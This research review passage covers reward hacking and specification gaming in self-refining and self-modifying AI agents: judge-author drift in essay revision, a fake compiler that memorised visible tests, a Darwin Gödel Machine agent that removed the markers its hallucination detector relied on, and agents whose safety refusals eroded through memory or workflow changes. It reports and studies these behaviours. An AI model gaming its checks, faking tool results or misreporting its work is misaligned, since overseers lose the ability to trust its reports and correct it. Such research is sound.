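Feedback can also lead a model away from what people want even when nobody designed the task to reward deception. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had language models improve 23 personal essays for college applications. One copy of a model judged each essay, giving advice and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities rated every version by the same criteria, three to an essay, without seeing the earlier versions.

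With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The judge and the human raters agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human raters saw either no improvement or a decline after the first round.

A second judge, also GPT-3.5, scored each essay without the preceding conversation, and its ratings stayed close to the human ones. Using a language model as a judge was therefore not enough to produce the gap. To find out what part the conversation played, Pan and colleagues let each role see either one or three earlier rounds:

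- When both roles saw the same number of rounds, the gap was clear, and it was larger with three rounds than with one.
- When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant.
- With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human ratings rose towards the end.

Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same context misread the criteria in the same way, so the author makes a change that the judge wrongly considers an improvement. Seeing that the author had followed its advice does not seem to explain the judge's higher marks. A judge that saw three rounds while the author saw one had plenty of opportunity to notice this, and the gap was still not significant.

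This loop involved no selection, because every new version replaced the old one whatever its score, and the weights stayed fixed. The drift came from tendencies the model already had, which the shared conversation strengthened. That may explain why the stronger model did better here, while the stronger models in the checklist task gamed the scorer more. GPT-4 was less prone to misjudging essays, whereas discovering what an unreliable scorer rewards takes skill.

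### Reasoning models in 2026

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) tested newer models, though companies have since replaced most of these too. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer service agent could share its rating link only with friendly customers. Every leading model gamed its score at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

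Only two of the settings gave models repeated attempts with feedback. In these, a model had three tries at a programming problem and saw the expected and actual outputs after each one. One of the tests expected a wrong answer, so a model could pass them all only by giving an answer that contradicted the problem. The other six settings could involve many steps, but they didn't test whether a model learned to game from one scored attempt to the next. The study's overall rates are evidence of how readily models game, but they don't measure what repeated feedback adds.

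Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' main result comes from comparing four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed the settings more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. On average, the increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of this reflects greater ability, because the earlier models often couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to game them. In one pair, the outer loop also included another kind of training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

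The base models already gamed to some extent, and the training increased it. The study can't show whether training had rewarded similar exploits or only taught a style of reasoning that finds them. Letting the models reason more before answering also raised the overall rate of gaming for all six models tested, though only slightly for some. Each model gamed less in at least one setting when it reasoned more.

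Letting models give up on an impossible task and telling them not to use the specific exploit each reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Both remedies worked less well in the programming settings with repeated attempts than in some of the others. Failed tests may have kept drawing the models' attention to what the score required, but the settings differed in too many other ways to tell.

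### Search that prefers the higher score

An outer loop can also act on what a model produces instead of on its weights. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, put such a loop around coding agents that had to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could run a set of visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The gap between the two pass rates,

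$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program.

One run shows the effect of the outer loop. The task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can execute. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The fake came from the base model, but the search kept it over the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

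Longer searches give such a program more chances to appear. If each step had a 2% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one in 50 steps would be $1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64$, and a search that keeps the program with the best visible score would keep it. In the experiments, more search didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. The search method mattered less than the model, and the method with the smallest gap for one agent could have the largest for another.

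Deliberate exploits were rare, however. Most of the gap arose because agents built features that worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, but much of it may be ordinary failure at a difficult task. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but rose by 25 points for the compiler. So better tests help if the agent can do what they require, but may not if the task is too hard.

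### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A search can revise the agent as well as its programs. Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, as Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm had done.

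Their system, DGM, starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights and the program around it. That program contains the agent's tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. Only the program can change. Each round has four steps:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, as do agents with fewer offspring.
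2. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test with 10 problems. If it does well enough, it faces more.
4. If it works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. On the full set of another test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Since the model's weights never changed, the gain came from using the same model better, including through finer editing tools and several attempts at each problem. Agents developed on one test also improved on the other, which suggests that they hadn't merely exploited the peculiarities of a single test.

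The archive lets a line of agents get worse before it gets better, as happened twice among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. The search didn't directly reward these temporary declines, because it judged each parent by its own score and number of offspring. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. An agent's value then depends partly on its descendants' results, much as an early episode's value depends partly on later episodes when reward is counted over the whole trial.

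### A perfect score and an unrepaired fault

Zhang and colleagues also gave DGM the different goal of changing the agent's code to stop it from inventing tool use. When a conversation became very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool, including the results, instead of using the tool. For instance, it might claim that all the tests had passed when it had run none.

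The score ran from 0 to 2. It rewarded agents first for records without imaginary tool use, and then for real tool use. To detect imaginary tool use, the system added special markers to its record of genuine tool use. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a record.

In 150 rounds, the best genuine attempt scored 1.67. Another agent, only two modifications away from the original, scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem of imaginary tool use. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Like EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic, the agent gained by changing the record on which its score was based.

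The frozen model wrote this modification, and the search rated it above a real improvement. The edit looks like an ordinary change to a log's format, so it is unclear whether the model meant to evade the check. The outer loop would have favoured the edit either way, because the score didn't depend on the model's intent. The search scored each agent on only three problems, which saved compute but left few chances to expose a false solution.

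The agents couldn't see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues report that such cases were more frequent when agents could see it, but give no counts. Hiding the code therefore seems to help, though an agent achieved the perfect score while it was hidden. In the main experiments, where the goal was to solve programming problems, the researchers found no harmful behaviour. DGM keeps a complete archive of changes, which allowed people to find the faulty repair by reading the code.

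### Revising the procedure that makes revisions

In DGM, people write the rest of the procedure for proposing improvements, and it stays fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes more of that procedure editable. Each hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs the task and the other modifies the whole program, including itself. The original DGM assumed that an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own code. That assumption fails in other fields, since an agent that gets better at judging scientific papers needn't get better at programming.

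The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes results in several fields. The score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.710, against 0.630 for an existing system. On Polyglot, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about the same as DGM's. The score for writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Versions that could not change the part of themselves that makes revisions improved little or not at all.

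The agents also acquired features nobody had asked for. They began to track scores over generations and wrote notes to guide later modifications, such as a plan to combine the strengths of two earlier versions. When the paper reviewer started accepting 94% of submissions, the system detected and corrected this. The base model had probably learned such practices from its training text. The outer loop could keep these features if the agents that had them scored well, but a feature's presence in a successful agent doesn't prove that it helped.

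Some of what the agents learned transferred to a new task. Hyperagents developed on paper review and robot rewards gained 0.630 over 50 rounds when producing agents to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, while the initial hyperagents and agents from the original DGM gained nothing. When the developers continued the process over several runs, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

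The main experiments still used a fixed, handmade rule to choose parents. In early trials where the agents could revise that rule too, they found rules that beat random choice but not the handmade one. The Decoder reports that the developers warn that agents could exploit weaknesses in an evaluation without getting better at the task. A procedure that learns to make better revisions could also learn to make revisions that exploit the evaluation, and continue to do so in a new field, but the experiments include no reported case of this.

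### Safety lost while gaining experience

An agent's behaviour can deteriorate in ways that its score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after they had revised their weights, memory, tools or workflow, which is the order of steps they follow. These results cover two kinds of memory and one workflow:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple remedy |
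|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refused harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding workflow | Refused harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past ratings | Unsafe replies | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The remedies were reminders, to treat memories as references and not rules, or to consider safety when combining answers.

In the first row, a coding agent summarised its experience from three rounds of ordinary programming problems and then had those summaries in its context. Its weights didn't change, the problems were unrelated to the harmful requests, and nothing had selected for obedience to such requests. The comparison doesn't show whether the summaries weakened the refusals or whether any long text about getting code to work would have done so.

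An outer search that tested variants on coding problems produced the workflow in the second row. The winning variant generated three answers separately and then combined them, usually favouring more detailed ones. If each answer was a refusal with probability 0.363, and the workflow refused only when all three were refusals, it would refuse in $0.363^3$ or about 4.8% of cases. That is close to the measured 5.6%, although the three answers were probably not fully independent. The model may therefore have been as inclined to refuse as before. The search had selected a way of combining answers that discarded most refusals, because on coding problems a detailed answer is usually better than none.

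The third row comes from 40 cases in which Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand, recording which past actions had led to good ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. One agent told a person who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. The cases involved no outer loop, and the researchers chose memories that would mislead, so the result shows how readily models copy actions that earned good ratings, not how often misleading memories arise.

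A longer simulation let an agent collect its own memories over 100 conversations with customers. Its behaviour remained stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before the change, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was only one simulation, with ten test questions at each check, but it shows how one lucky result can change the behaviour of an agent whose weights are fixed.

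Models that trained on problems they had generated themselves lost safety more gradually, over 200 training steps. They lost it even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The outer loop rewarded only success at the problems, so it didn't preserve the tendency to refuse. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

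The results on tools reveal less about change over time. When agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average, but there was no earlier version to compare them with. Agents asked to adopt outside software with hidden malicious code refused at most 7.3% of the time. When two of the models were told to check for safety first, their refusal rate rose to almost 70%, so they could recognise many of the dangers but usually didn't look for them. The base models had this weakness from the start, and letting agents collect their own tools exposed it.
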